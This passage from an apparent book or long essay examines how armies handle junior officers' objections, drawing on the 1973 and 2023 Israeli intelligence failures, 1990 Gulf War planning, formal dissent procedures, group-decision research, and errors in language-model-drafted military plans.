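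A sentence recording that five of the six analysts disagreed would have corrected that impression, without a better source or a longer calculation. Mann in the north and Rami Luntz, who headed naval intelligence, also expected war, but their estimates never reached Aman's leaders. Both men had seen less of the best secret intelligence than Zeira's staff. They judged from the Syrian troops and Egyptian ships in front of them, so their estimates were more independent of Aman's than a better-informed officer's would have been.

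Zeira told the commission that secret listening devices inside Egypt were his insurance in case his analysts were wrong. Most historians of the episode think he refused to turn them on until a few days before the war, and then only for some hours, because he did not want to risk losing them over an attack he did not expect. Zeira denied this. His superiors knew the devices existed and took the lack of alarming intercepts as further evidence that war was not coming.

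Gilboa, who later ran Aman's research division, describes another warning in *Crucial Warning Goes Unheeded*. It arrived 22 hours before the attack, and Gilboa thinks it failed because the head of intelligence and the chief of staff were not in constant conversation. A lieutenant's paper had to pass through much more of the chain of command than a remark between those two generals.

### The defence that depended on a warning

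Israel's plan for holding the canal made Aman's judgement unusually important. *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* (Oren, 2022) explains that Israel could not afford a large standing army, so it kept conscripts and a small number of professionals on duty and relied on early warning from intelligence to call up reservists. About 450 soldiers held the forts along the canal, with some 300 tanks behind them. The planners counted on at least 48 hours' notice to bring up the reservists. A spy gave Israel a definite warning the night before the attack, which left less than half a day to do so.

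When Gedaliah put the papers aside, he was deciding whether a few hundred men would face the Egyptian army alone. The plan had no backup if Aman was wrong.

Oren doubts that another opinion would have helped. He writes that, with an election three weeks away, Meir and her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, thought calling up the reserves would do more harm than waiting, and that they trusted the army to repel any invasion easily. On his account, the Agranat Commission blamed the intelligence officers partly to spare the politicians. If he is right, the estimate that most needed challenging was the operational estimate of how long the troops at the canal could hold without the reserves. Siman-Tov's papers did not address that estimate, and three or four rival opinions about Egypt's intentions would not have done so either.

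### The drills that matched a captured plan

Fifty years later the warning came from a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for Aman. Israeli reports call her V. She ranked below any lieutenant but had much the same role, analysing and advising without making the decisions.

Her evidence was that Hamas's drills followed a plan Israel had already obtained. According to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, Israeli intelligence discovered an early version of a Hamas plan in 2018 to invade from Gaza, and obtained a detailed version in May 2022. The plan, which the army called Jericho Wall, described an assault to overrun the Gaza Division, the Israeli force along the border, and attack nearby bases and communities. Most senior officers who discussed it thought it described the force Hamas wanted to build one day. In July 2023 V reported that several battalions of Hamas's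 elite force were drilling twice a week, apparently to capture Israeli villages. She concluded that Hamas already had troops who could carry out the plan.

Hanauer and Connell report that a lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me." V wrote again in late September or early October. JDN's *יפה השעה להזהיר את העם”; ההתראה הנואשת של הקצינה שלא זכתה לקשב*, an Israeli news report in Hebrew, quotes emails in which she predicted an attack and wrote that intelligence probably could not warn of it early enough to prevent it. She also wrote that the army should work out how to limit the damage when it came.

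That second point was an objection to Israel's own defence plan. The army had built a six-metre wall with sensors and remote-controlled machine guns along the border, and trusted it enough to station fewer troops there. Citing the army's inquiries of February 2025, Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* reports that Southern Command's worst case was an infiltration by about 70 men at two places. Ynet, reporting testimony a year later, gives six to eight places and several dozen men. The two versions may come from different planning documents. In both, the expected raid was far smaller than the attack of 7 October 2023, when roughly 5,000 attackers crossed the border, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

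The planners had again assumed that intelligence would give them time to reinforce a thin line. The inquiry found that the army had relied too heavily "on intelligence, barriers, and defensive measures alone" (quoted in Dawn, 2025). The air force had no plan for a mass ground attack. Hamas disabled the sensors at the start, and Hanauer and Connell point out that even working sensors would have given only a few minutes' notice.

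### What the inquiries say about her warning

V's emails are hard to reconcile with the army's first published findings. According to Zitun's report, one of the main inquiries of February 2025 concluded that nobody had seen the attack coming, "not even at the lowest intelligence level". A later review committee led by retired general Sami Turgeman found that the army "did not investigate the primary whistleblower", according to Israel National News. The chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, then ordered a separate investigation of how the army had handled Jericho Wall and appointed another retired general, Roni Numa, to lead it.

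V had said that Hamas could carry out the plan and was determined to. For a defence plan that needed months to change, that mattered more than a date. One might still defend the inquiry's sentence on narrow grounds, because she had given no date and no officer concluded on the night before the attack that it was hours away.

It is also unclear how many people agreed with her. Hanauer and Connell write of many analysts and border sentries who saw a large attack coming. Numa's committee heard that only two or three fairly junior non-commissioned officers in military intelligence insisted Hamas could act on the plan. Both accounts can be true if the sentries reported the drills they saw and only a few people concluded this from them. The smaller number comes from testimony to an official investigation, but some of the witnesses had careers to protect.

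JDN reports that the Gaza Division's intelligence officer dismissed V's scenario as wholly imaginary. Lieutenant Colonel Aryeh Amidror, who held that post, petitioned a court in March 2026 against his dismissal from the army. Israel National News' *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed* describes his court papers. In them, he says he asked for the search for Hamas exercises that led V to her discovery, and he quotes an email telling her that he meant to raise the assessment, not bring it down. He also called a discussion to challenge the division's assumptions, and says a summary reached the chief of staff.

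But he did not invite V to the discussion and scheduled it for after the autumn holidays. Hamas attacked on the last of those holidays. The army replied that warning was part of his job, which he denies. The court rejected his petition.

Going by the two accounts, Amidror may have neither brushed V off nor given her a hearing. He may well have thought that he was taking the matter seriously. But he arranged a meeting about V's evidence without V, who understood it best, so a general could not have asked her what had convinced her.

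Several senior commanders did not know of Hamas's plan before the war. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff in 2023, first heard of it after the war had begun. JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures* reports that intelligence officers had dismissed the plan as unrealistic when they got it. Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan* says that nobody briefed Shlomi Binder, who ran the Operations Division. Others saw the 2022 version but were not told about the one from 2018. Ynet's sources think Southern Command might have asked for more troops on the border if they had known that Hamas had worked on the idea for five years.

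Each of these officers heard at most one fragment and compared it with a belief that everyone around him held. The army's summary, quoted in NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025), calls the belief that Hamas neither wanted nor was preparing for a large war an "(incorrect) assumption." Krämer (2025), in *IDF admits grave failures ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks*, reports the finding that nobody had discussed the question "what if we're wrong?" According to the Center for Israel Education, the Agranat Commission had identified three of the same faults in 1973, including missed warning signs.

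Numa's investigation was still unfinished in July 2026. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *رئيس فريق التحقيق بوثيقة "جدار أريحا" يقرّ: فشلنا في فهم حماس*, an Arabic report on its early conclusions, says that his team blames how officers interpreted their information under three successive chiefs of staff, not a shortage of information. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* reports that Numa also said he was shocked to find serious people in some units who had thought speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and the culture. V's contribution was to recognise what the men in the drills were practising, beyond the words that a transcript would have preserved.

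### One corps or two, 1990

After Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990, the United States sent troops to defend Saudi Arabia. In September their commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, thought his staff's ideas for an attack were not creative enough and asked the Army for new planners. The Army sent four graduates of its School of Advanced Military Studies, led by Lieutenant Colonel Joe Purvis. Stars and Stripes' *Left hook deception hastened Gulf War's end* describes the group as majors and lieutenant colonels nicknamed the "Jedi Knights". Purvis would have outranked the junior officers in most units, but in a headquarters full of generals he could only advise.

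Schwarzkopf gave them two weeks to find the best way to drive Iraq out of Kuwait "given the forces we have available", in the words of his memoirs, which Benson quotes in a study of the school. Those forces were one Army corps, the Marines and the allied contingents.

The planners drew up the single-corps attack Schwarzkopf had asked for, but early in October they told him that it was too risky and that he needed a second corps. A single corps could not swing far out into the desert around the Iraqi defences and also protect the long supply route behind it. It would have to attack more or less straight into Kuwait, against a larger army that had had weeks to dig in, with no strong reserve if the attack stalled.

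Schwarzkopf agreed with the planners that an offensive needed more troops, but he had thought so before they arrived. At Camp David in early August he had told President George Bush that an offensive would take a much larger force and many months to prepare. When his chief of staff presented the one-corps plan in Washington on 10 and 11 October, Schwarzkopf had him add that the command could not guarantee success without another corps. White House officials disliked the plan's frontal attack for their own reasons. Later that month Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, flew to Riyadh, heard the planners' two-corps version and promised the troops. Bush announced the reinforcement on 8 November, and the second corps came from Germany.

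The commander already had general doubts, and the planners gave him a worked-out plan with visible weaknesses that he could show to the people who controlled the troops. They probably had more influence on how the second corps would be used, in a wide sweep through the desert west of Kuwait, than on whether it came. Because the commander welcomed their objection, the 1990 case is not proof that generals listen to unwelcome ones.

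The route the objection took may matter more. Schwarzkopf had asked a question, and Purvis's team answered him in person, with no superior in between to hold back the answer as Gedaliah had. Saying "not with these forces" carried little risk because the general had sent for people to tell him what was possible. It still took some independence, since officers who wanted only to please him could have polished the one-corps plan and kept their opinion of it to themselves.

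Nobody can say whether the planners were right, because the attack they feared never took place and its casualties can't be known. One corps might have been enough, since the ground war in February 1991 lasted about 100 hours and the Iraqi army turned out much weaker than American intelligence had thought.

### Why disasters make objectors look good

If the Egyptian troops had finished their exercise and gone home, Siman-Tov's two papers would probably have stayed in the files, and historians who start from disasters would never have looked for them. Leigh-Mallory's mistaken forecast did survive, but he was an air chief marshal writing to the supreme commander.

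An invented example shows how much this distorts the record. Suppose an army makes 1,000 plans, and 10 percent have a serious flaw. An officer reviews them all and objects to 80 percent of the flawed plans but only 20 percent of the sound ones.

| | Flawed plans | Sound plans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| He objects | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| He does not object | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

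Of his 260 objections, 80 are right, or about 31 percent, although he judges both sound and flawed plans correctly four times out of five. Sound plans are so much more common that his mistakes about them account for most of his objections.

Suppose commanders ignore the officer's objections and every flawed plan ends in disaster. Historians study the 100 disasters, find that he warned of 80 of them, and conclude that he was remarkably good at spotting flawed plans. All 80 objections in their books are correct because they don't look up the other 180, which concerned operations that went well.

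The record is also distorted when commanders do listen. A sound objection then leads to a changed plan and an uneventful operation, and may later look like needless worry, as Purvis's might. Only ignored warnings are clearly proved right or wrong. Three well-known cases can therefore show how an objection gets stuck, but not how often objectors are right, and armies do not seem to keep the figures needed to work that out.

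Even with complete files, it would be hard to score how often objectors were right. Ynet and Zitun differ on the exact dates, but both report that Hamas came close to attacking in 2022 and again in the spring of 2023, and Zitun says it postponed to give its elite force more time to prepare. An analyst who had forecast an attack for that spring would have been right about the plan and the intention but wrong about the date, and her superiors would have recorded a false alarm. Ynet also reports that Raad Saad, the Hamas commander who wrote the plan, opposed carrying it out because he expected Israel's response to ruin Gaza and destroy Hamas. The Israeli officers who thought Hamas would not dare to attack were reasoning much as he did.

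The night before the attack suggests what forgotten alarms look like. Fabian's *IDF identified Deif, other top Hamas commanders entering tunnels* lists signs that Israeli intelligence noticed, including senior commanders going underground and men uncovering rocket-launching shafts. Some had happened several times before without an attack, some had other explanations, and other signs that night pointed to routine. The combination was unusual, but the army's investigators thought that even a full picture might have led top officers to prepare for a limited raid, not for war.

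### What it costs to listen

The share of objections that are correct depends heavily on how many plans are flawed. If only 1 percent of plans are flawed, the same officer is right in about 4 percent of his objections. If 30 percent are flawed, he is right in about 63 percent. Warnings of a surprise attack resemble the first case, since there is no attack on most days. Objections to a hurried supply plan may be closer to the second.

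An objection that is right 31 percent of the time is still very informative for a commander, because it raises the estimated chance of a serious flaw from 10 percent to 31 percent. The officer's silence is also informative, since only 20 of the 740 plans he passes, or 2.7 percent, are seriously flawed.

What the commander should do next depends on how long it takes to check an objection. Suppose one staff officer needs half a day to examine each objection, and that he confirms three-quarters of the real flaws and clears all the sound plans. The 260 examinations take 130 days of work and stop 60 of the 100 bad plans, so avoiding each failure takes a little over two days of one officer's time. That is very little time when lives depend on the plan, even though most of the examinations find no flaw. If the commander instead abandoned every plan the junior officer objected to, he would lose 180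 sound plans to avoid 80 failures, and he would soon stop asking for the officer's opinion.

When two equally skilled officers both object, and their errors are independent, the chance of a flaw rises to 64 percent. Aman's readers in 1973 could have applied this reasoning if they had known how many analysts expected war, but the five analysts worked in one department and shared many of their reports, so their errors were probably not independent.

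Israel's commanders had a range of possible responses in both years. Calling up the reserves took people away from their work and cost a great deal of money, and a few needless call-ups would have made the next one harder to order. Commanders could reasonably have wanted better evidence than a lieutenant's reading of an exercise before calling up the reserves. Passing the lieutenant's paper up to Aman, however, would only have caused Gedaliah some embarrassment. In 2023 the army could have spent an hour in July hearing V explain her comparison, or moved soldiers from elsewhere to put more companies on the border through the holidays.

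Another advantage of her advice to plan for an attack without warning was that nobody had to believe she was right about Hamas to accept it. An officer who put the chance of an invasion at 4 percent could have accepted it, because the existing defence had no fallback if the sensors and the intelligence failed together.

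## Rights to object and appointed critics

V warned a lieutenant colonel that Hamas was ready to invade, but he didn't have to give her more than the one-sentence reply he sent. For two centuries, armies have tried to give objections more weight. Some let officers put their disagreement on file, some require the planner to answer it in writing, and some appoint a person or group to disagree. Hardly any army seems to have measured the results. Psychologists have tested similar ideas, mostly on students, and got clearer results, but in much simpler settings.

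### The chief of staff who shared the blame

In nineteenth-century Prussia a nobleman could command an army without any training for it. Reformers could not change that, so after Napoleon beat the Prussians in 1806 they began giving commanders professionally trained chiefs of staff. The German colonel Christian Millotat explains in the Strategic Studies Institute's *Understanding the Prussian-German General Staff System* (1992) that, unlike other assistants, the chief could press his advice on any matter until the commander decided, and the commander had to listen. The chief also shared responsibility for the result.

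The commander and his chief of staff argued in private. If they agreed, the order went out as one decision, and no one else learned who had given way. If they disagreed, the commander decided, and the chief could record his opinion in the war diary, the headquarters' official record. He then had to carry out the order with all his energy, however wrong he thought it. *Training and Development of German General Staff Officers* (Westphal, 1948) limits the right to record an opinion to important cases and to chiefs of staff from corps level up. Westphal had been chief of staff to an army and an army group in the Second World War, and wrote his account for American military historians.

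A diary entry's force came from who might read it, since it didn't stop an order or oblige the commander to reply in writing. In the First World War, the German supreme command increasingly held chiefs of staff, rather than their commanders, responsible for mistakes. While General von Einem led the 3rd Army, from September 1914 until the armistice, the supreme command replaced five of his chiefs and never consulted him. A chief who expected to lose his post over a failed attack had good reason to check the supply figures himself.

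However, the commanders lost authority, and by 1918 some were close to figureheads. When a chief ran the army in practice, nobody filled the chief's role of objecting to his decisions. Westphal notes with approval that commander and chief had also passed through the same schools. This training helped them understand each other quickly, but it also made them likely to share mistaken beliefs.

In the mid-1930s Ludwig Beck, then chief of the army general staff, had his officers examine the custom of shared responsibility, and they found that nobody had ever written it down. Some proposed a line in the new wartime manual making the commander alone accountable, but Beck refused. He resigned in 1938 over Hitler's plans against Czechoslovakia. His successor was Franz Halder, who in 1940 kept the plan for Russia despite his supply staff's figures. Halder dropped shared responsibility from the manual.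 The Strategic Studies Institute study dates the end of the right to record objections in the diary to 1938, while Westphal remembered it as probably early 1939. Millotat thinks the change was sensible because most senior commanders by then had staff training.

Westphal did not know whether Hitler was behind the repeal. He believed it had done no harm to the chiefs' authority, yet he wanted the right back for large or independent commands, where a chief might have to restrain "the unbridled will of the commander". He would have kept it for decisive occasions because frequent use would weaken it. Both authors admired the General Staff, and neither describes a diary entry that changed an order. The right would probably have done little against Hitler, who took direct command of the army in December 1941, because a commander worries about a diary if a superior may read it, and Hitler had no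 superior.

### Nonconcurrence

In the U.S. Army, an officer who wants a decision writes a staff study, which sets out a problem and recommends a solution. Under the format in the Army's 1997 staff manual, FM 101-5, he sends it to every staff section with an interest in the matter. Each section marks it "concur" or "nonconcur" and gives its reasons if it objects. The officer can change the study to meet the objection. If he won't, he must write a "consideration of nonconcurrence" that explains why, and sign or initial it. The commander then receives the proposal, the objection and the answer together.

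Suppose the supply section nonconcurs with the three-day advance in the fuel example because it doubts that the convoys can average 48 km/h. The operations officer then has to write down why he thinks they can. If his only reason is that a planning table gives 50 km/h, he will probably notice how weak it is when he signs the document, and the commander may notice too.

The right belongs to the section, though. A captain can draft the objection, but his section chief decides whether it goes forward, so a superior like Siman-Tov's could still block it. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC 2014) gives the right to individuals, so any employee who helped write or review a document can enter a nonconcurrence. When the NRC later revised the process, it considered staff surveys and a study of reprisal, which suggests that some employees were still afraid to use it.

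Officials can also make objections too easy to raise or too easy to leave out. The Department of Energy's *Concurrence Review* procedure discourages idle refusals by requiring reviewers to give a rationale if they will not agree to a draft directive. The review typically lasts two weeks. In a U.S. Marine Corps template for decision papers, by contrast, "Opposing Views" and "Other Staff Positions" are optional headings, and the author is supposed to keep the paper to one page, or two if the issue is complex. An author short of space may therefore leave the objections out.

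Staff sections also need a written document to nonconcur with. The service chiefs knew the plan for the Iran raid only from briefings, so no staff could have nonconcurred with it. Brigade staffs in a hurry also work from a map and a briefing, and the order follows within hours. Nobody seems to have published how often sections nonconcur or how often commanders side with them.

### Israel's devil's advocate office

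After the surprise attack of 1973, Aman created a small office to argue against its own assessments. The office's Aramaic name, Ipcha Mistabra, means roughly "the opposite is more likely". Yosef Kuperwasser, who had run Aman's research division, described its work in a 2007 Brookings Institution paper. Experienced officers read the division's assessments and build the case for a different conclusion. They send their papers directly to the head of Aman and the main decision makers, so no superior in between can hold one back.

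The office did its job in 2023. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, in papers dated 21 and 26 September its head challenged the belief that Hamas wanted quiet. He repeated the argument at the intelligence branch's annual assessment session on the 26th and in front of the head of military intelligence the next day. He expected Hamas to start a confrontation soon because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was showing signs of recovery.

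This account comes from a letter the officer wrote in December 2023, which an Israeli television channel obtained. By then he had good reason to show that he had given warning. He wrote that the two papers went to all the decision makers in the army and the government, but the report mentions no reply, and the prevailing assessment did not change.

His argument, as reported, gave a reason why Hamas might want to act now, but "a confrontation" could have meant a week of rockets. It did not mention the drills that V had matched to a captured plan, which were evidence that Hamas was able to invade. A general who heard both officers would have had a much better case than either made alone. The office could send its papers to the top without a superior's permission, but that right did not give it access to the evidence in another unit's emails.

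### Red teams and "reasonable challenge"

A red team challenges a single plan, as the Israeli office challenges intelligence in general. The commander picks people who did not write the plan. They list what must be true for it to work, argue the enemy's side, look for ways it could fail, and report before the commander decides. Holloway's officers wanted outside review of this kind for the Iran raid.

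The US Army trained appointed critics at the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS) at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. The U.S. Army (2014) gives the school's founding year as 2006. Coffee or Die Magazine, which covers military affairs, gives it as 2004 and traces the school to a Pentagon team that blamed groupthink and fixed ideas for commanders' slowness to adapt to insurgents. An archived UFMCS course page describes an 18-week course that took mainly majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels and included a week of practical work. Captains could attend only by exception. The school also taught exercises for ordinary meetings. In one, each person writes an idea on an unsigned card, and the group scores the cards before anyone knows who wrote them.

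In late 2020 the magazine reported that the Army was moving the school's $2.5 million budget to other priorities, and the school has since closed. Bryce Hoffman, the first civilian to graduate from its red-team leader course, called it the gold standard for such training. Another graduate, who blogs anonymously as logos52, thinks the Army was right to close the school. In *On Red Team's Closure*, he writes that the methods took days of workshops that busy commanders had no time for, and made some leaders hesitate over dangers nobody could specify. Neither man offers figures on whether plans that went through a red team turned out better. Commanders can still appoint a red team, but the number of serving officers who have taken the full course must be shrinking.

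Britain focused more on how people raise and receive objections. The Iraq Inquiry under Sir John Chilcot reported in 2016 on the decision to invade in 2003. Chilcot said of the intelligence and assessments behind the policy, "They were not challenged, and they should have been." The Ministry of Defence responded with guidance on "reasonable challenge", included in *The Good Operation*, a 2018 handbook for people who plan and oversee operations. The guidance encourages staff to question assumptions civilly and with evidence, and their superiors to invite such questions and take them seriously.

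Anyone can use this, including a lieutenant, and it takes almost no time. But it is only advice, and a brigadier can follow most of it by thanking the lieutenant warmly, without changing anything. It probably helps most under commanders who would have listened anyway.

### Facts that only one person knows

All these devices work only if somebody knows there is something to object to. Often nobody does, because each person holds one piece of the evidence that looks harmless on its own. Garold Stasser and William Titus studied this in 1985 with groups of four students who had to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. They made candidate A the best, with eight good points and four bad ones. When every student read all the information about the candidates, 83 percent of the groups chose A.

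In another version, each student saw all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones. Each saw a different two, so the group still had the full list. Only 24 percent of these groups chose A.

Stasser and Titus later explained the result with a simple model of who mentions what. Say each member has a 40 percent chance of bringing up any fact he knows. A fact that all four know will come up with probability

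1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.87,

and a fact that only one of them knows with probability 0.40. The group can then expect to hear 8 × 0.40 = 3.2 of A's good points and 4 × 0.87 ≈ 3.5 of the bad ones. The best candidate comes out of the discussion sounding slightly worse than average, although nobody has lied, bullied anyone or kept a secret.

In a 2012 meta-analysis, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod pooled 65 studies of this type, covering 3,189 groups. Groups whose members each held part of the evidence were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which everybody had all of it. Groups that brought up more of the separately held facts tended to choose better. Whether members met in person or over computers made no difference.

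A staff can already remedy this by having every section brief in turn. If each of the four students had read out everything in his packet, the group would have heard all eight good points. The remedy fails when a section briefs only its conclusion, as observers of Army exercises recommend, because the briefer may hold back a fact that matters to another section.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

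Charles Schwenk combined the results of experiments on devil's advocacy in a 1990 review. Participants typically received an expert's recommended plan, either alone or with a critique of its assumptions, and those given the critique made better decisions. Schwenk found weaker evidence for dialectical inquiry, in which a second expert presents a complete counter-plan. This result is convenient for a staff with little time, because criticizing a plan is much quicker than writing another.

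In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues compared student groups in which one member sincerely disagreed with groups in which a member was asked to play devil's advocate. They tested three versions of the role, including one in which the others knew that the advocate believed what she was arguing. Sincere dissent prompted more and better ideas than any of the three. In a related experiment that year, Nemeth's team found that listening to a devil's advocate led people to think of further support for their original opinion.

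The two results are consistent because Schwenk compared criticism with no criticism, while Nemeth compared two kinds of critic. A commander with no doubters on his staff gains something by appointing one, but if he already has a real dissenter like V, he would do better to hear from her. Nemeth's third version suggests a problem for Israel's office, whose head seems to have believed his own warnings in September 2023. His readers knew that it was his job to disagree, so they could easily mistake a real warning for a routine exercise.

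The students in these experiments were mostly strangers, with no ranks, no careers at stake and an hour for the task. Their packets also contained a hidden right answer, while a headquarters can't know whether its own information contains one. Some differences favour the headquarters. Dennis Stewart and Stasser found in 1995 that groups brought up more separately held facts when everyone knew who was the expert on what, and in a headquarters each staff section's expertise is already known. Rank is a disadvantage if a captain waits to hear what the colonel thinks before speaking.

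Professionals show the same tendency. In 1996, James Larson and colleagues gave hospital teams of a resident, an intern and a medical student two cases to diagnose. Facts that all three had seen came up more often, and earlier, than facts that only one had seen. But the senior doctor increasingly repeated the separately held facts as the discussion went on, which kept them under discussion. A chief of staff could do the same. The direction of the student results therefore probably holds in a headquarters, but the figure of eight times should not be assumed to apply there.

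### Ritual and blame

Betts argued in 1978 that officials would indulge an appointed devil's advocate and then disregard him. In a large office, dissent can become routine in this way. Sections write "concur" on papers they have not read, the contrary memo arrives every month, and the commander can say that he has heard all views. On this argument, formal dissent is worse than none because it gives the false impression that a plan has been examined.

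The usual reply is that a record of objections influences even people who find it tedious, because it changes who will be blamed. Leigh-Mallory's letter about the Normandy drop protected him and left Eisenhower to answer for the decision. An officer who signs a consideration of nonconcurrence is in Eisenhower's position on a smaller scale.

But fear of blame can also push people to agree, as it did Göring over the Stalingrad airlift. A record of objections would not have changed that. A signed statement of how many tons he would deliver each day, and with how many aircraft, might have, because it would have made promising the airlift as dangerous to him as refusing it. Armies that record only dissent don't require such statements from people who give optimistic assurances.

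Putting an objection on record can also protect the objector from blame, so he may stop arguing when he should be asking to speak to the general. This is one reason to prefer the old German arrangement, in which a chief of staff could lose his post if the attack failed, even if he had recorded his dissent in the diary.

What matters most, I would expect from these cases, is which side has to write.

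In Israel the critic wrote two papers and, as far as his account shows, no reader had to answer either. Nonconcurrence, by contrast, requires whoever wrote the plan to answer objections, and his superiors can see how well he answered them.

### Standing or procedure

Some of these devices work only if the commander cannot easily ignore the person in the post, while others would work at least partly no matter who held it.

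| Device | Who objects | What the other side must do | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissent in the war diary | Chief of staff, from corps level up | Listen before deciding | Standing |
| Nonconcurrence | A staff section | Change the paper or sign a reply | Procedure, and a section chief willing to object |
| Devil's advocate office | Its head | Receive the papers | Procedure for delivery, standing for belief |
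| Red team | People outside the planning group | Hear the findings | Standing, mainly access to the commander |
| Reasonable challenge | Anyone | Invite questions and consider them | Standing |
| Every section briefs its facts in turn | Nobody in particular | Hear them all | Procedure |

An army can introduce a procedure by changing a form, or remove one by rewriting a manual, as Halder could with the diary right. A procedure works for a timid captain as well as a bold one. Standing takes longer to acquire, and a manual could not have given a lieutenant the standing of a German chief of staff. The chief had it because he had passed a hard selection, knew the commander's business as well as the commander did, and stood to lose his post if the plan failed.

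## Do officers catch errors in drafts they did not write?

A captain assigned to validate a brigade's supply annex can reject any part of it, but he has to notice the errors first. He may catch fewer because he did not write the annex, or more because he has more time to check it. No army seems to have run a trial to find out which effect is larger. But a brigade and two military colleges have tried planning this way, and researchers in medicine and software have measured parts of the problem.

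### Three orders at Fort Polk

Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie gave the Modern War Institute the fullest military account, which covers their brigade's 2026 rotation at Fort Polk. The brigade wrote three complete operations orders in about 23 hours each. Within an hour of receiving the division's order, it also sent its battalions a full warning order, the early notice that lets them start preparing. The captains say most brigades are slower, though no other staff planned the same operations by hand for comparison.

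They divided the work as follows.

| Stage | What the software did | What the officers did |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt of mission | Listed tasks, limits, command relationships and deadlines from the division's order | Interpreted and checked the list |
| Mission analysis | Sorted the documents into a structured draft | Chose the essential tasks, judged assumptions and risks |
| Course of action development | Nothing | Built the concepts at the map |
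| Orders production | Turned the spoken plan into an order, built timelines and matrices | Corrected the drafts |
| Coordination meeting | Wrote questions about weak points | Put the questions to the staff and answered them |
| Approval | Nothing | Set the intent, accepted risk, authorised fires, signed |

The operations officer went into the mission analysis briefing with a working draft instead of the folder of marked-up notes he might otherwise have had. The captains count this as a gain, and it probably is for a staff four hours into a 24-hour cycle. But marking up notes is also how an officer learns the division's order.

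The section chiefs found several kinds of error in the drafts. Two kinds concern control measures, the named lines, boundaries and points on a map that keep units from colliding or firing on each other. One such measure is a phase line, which units typically report crossing.

| Error in the draft | What it could cause | How a reviewer can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit name | The wrong battalion gets the task | Compare it with the division's list of units |
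| Phase lines in reverse order | A unit halts too early or too late | Trace the lines on the map |
| Invented control measure | Units look for a line that is on nobody's map | Search for the name in the original order |
| Travel time wrong by 30 to 60 minutes | Two units miss their meeting | Calculate it again from distance and speed |

A one-hour error in travel time can make a plan fail. In the fuel example, a convoy that averages 50 km/h covers the 300 km to the brigade in six hours. If the trip takes seven hours, the average is about 43 km/h, which is below the 48 km/h the plan needs.

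In each of these cases, a careful reader could point to an error on the page, which he cannot do with an omission. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes from speech, warns that clinicians may find omissions especially hard to spot because they have to recognise what is absent. If a program lists the tasks in the division's order but misses one, the section chief can compare every line of the list with the order and find them all correct. He will see the gap only if he starts from the order and looks for each task in the list.

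### The errors nobody counted

The captains attribute the errors their section chiefs caught to training and discipline, not to luck. They do not say how many errors the drafts contained or how many the chiefs missed. If the chiefs caught 12, the drafts may have contained 12 or 40. Some missed errors would be noticed later, because a battalion commander who can't find a phase line on his map will call and ask. But a travel time that is an hour short may never be noticed, because the late arrival looks like an ordinary delay.

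A staff can estimate its misses without planting any errors. Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two officers who check the same draft without conferring can use the same arithmetic:

total errors ≈ errors A found × errors B found ÷ errors both found.

Suppose Captain A finds 20 errors, Captain B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. A found two-thirds of the errors that B found, so he presumably found about two-thirds of all the errors in the draft, which makes about 30 in total. Together the captains found 25, so about five remain unfound.

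The estimate will be too low if the two officers tend to miss the same errors, for instance because neither looks for omissions. Even so, a brigade that had two officers check one annex in each exercise would learn more about how many errors its officers miss than it could from the captains' article.

### A flawed plan in a war game

The team that heard "The machine said it was okay" was playing a war game about the Pacific at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. Its members were taking a course for theatre army staffs, the headquarters that manage the Army's part in a whole region. According to Wilcox and Metcalf, they could use Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers discouraged its use at the outset because of experience with earlier games, but the players asked it for solutions as soon as the rules allowed.

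Donovan's plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources. The team worked from it for half an hour before realising that they could not carry it out with what they had, and even then one player defended it. Wilcox and Metcalf think the team nearly lost the game because of the delay. They describe this as anchoring, in which the first proposal or number people see pulls their later judgements towards it.

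The players caught the error late, only because the game went on and the plan ran into the limits. In war, that could mean after the troops had moved. A supply officer who compared the plan's tasks with the available means at the start, as the feasibility test requires, would probably have found the error in a few minutes. Wilcox and Metcalf do not report whether a team without software made a similar mistake. Officers could ignore supply before they had language models, as Halder showed in 1940.

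Donovan was also a poor choice for that problem. That December, Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) wrote in a commentary, *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, that Donovan lacked computational and geospatial reasoning, which a planner needs to judge whether forces can reach a place in time. Later models are much better at arithmetic. That should leave fewer errors to catch, although a reviewer who has found nothing wrong in twenty drafts may not read the next one very closely.

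### Marines who asked about other people's fields

The Marine Corps Command and Staff College held five planning exercises in its 2024–25 academic year and gave a few students a language-model tool in four of them. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), by a teacher and a graduate of the college, draws on surveys and the vendor's usage records. Students used the tool most during mission analysis and less in the later steps. The few who kept using it said its answers improved, perhaps because they had learned to ask better questions.

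The students also used it more when working outside their own speciality. An Army artillery officer told Chapa and Cantu that he was much keener on it when the exercise made him a supply or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own fields, and most of them saw little need for it. When they did ask, they often found they already knew the answer.

The students behaved sensibly, because a beginner gains more from a basic answer than an expert does. But an artillery officer would notice at once if a howitzer's range were 5 km too long, and may still accept a fuel rate that is wrong by half. If staffs behave as these students did, officers will rely on software most where they are least able to correct it, and they will do so in the step that feeds into every later one.

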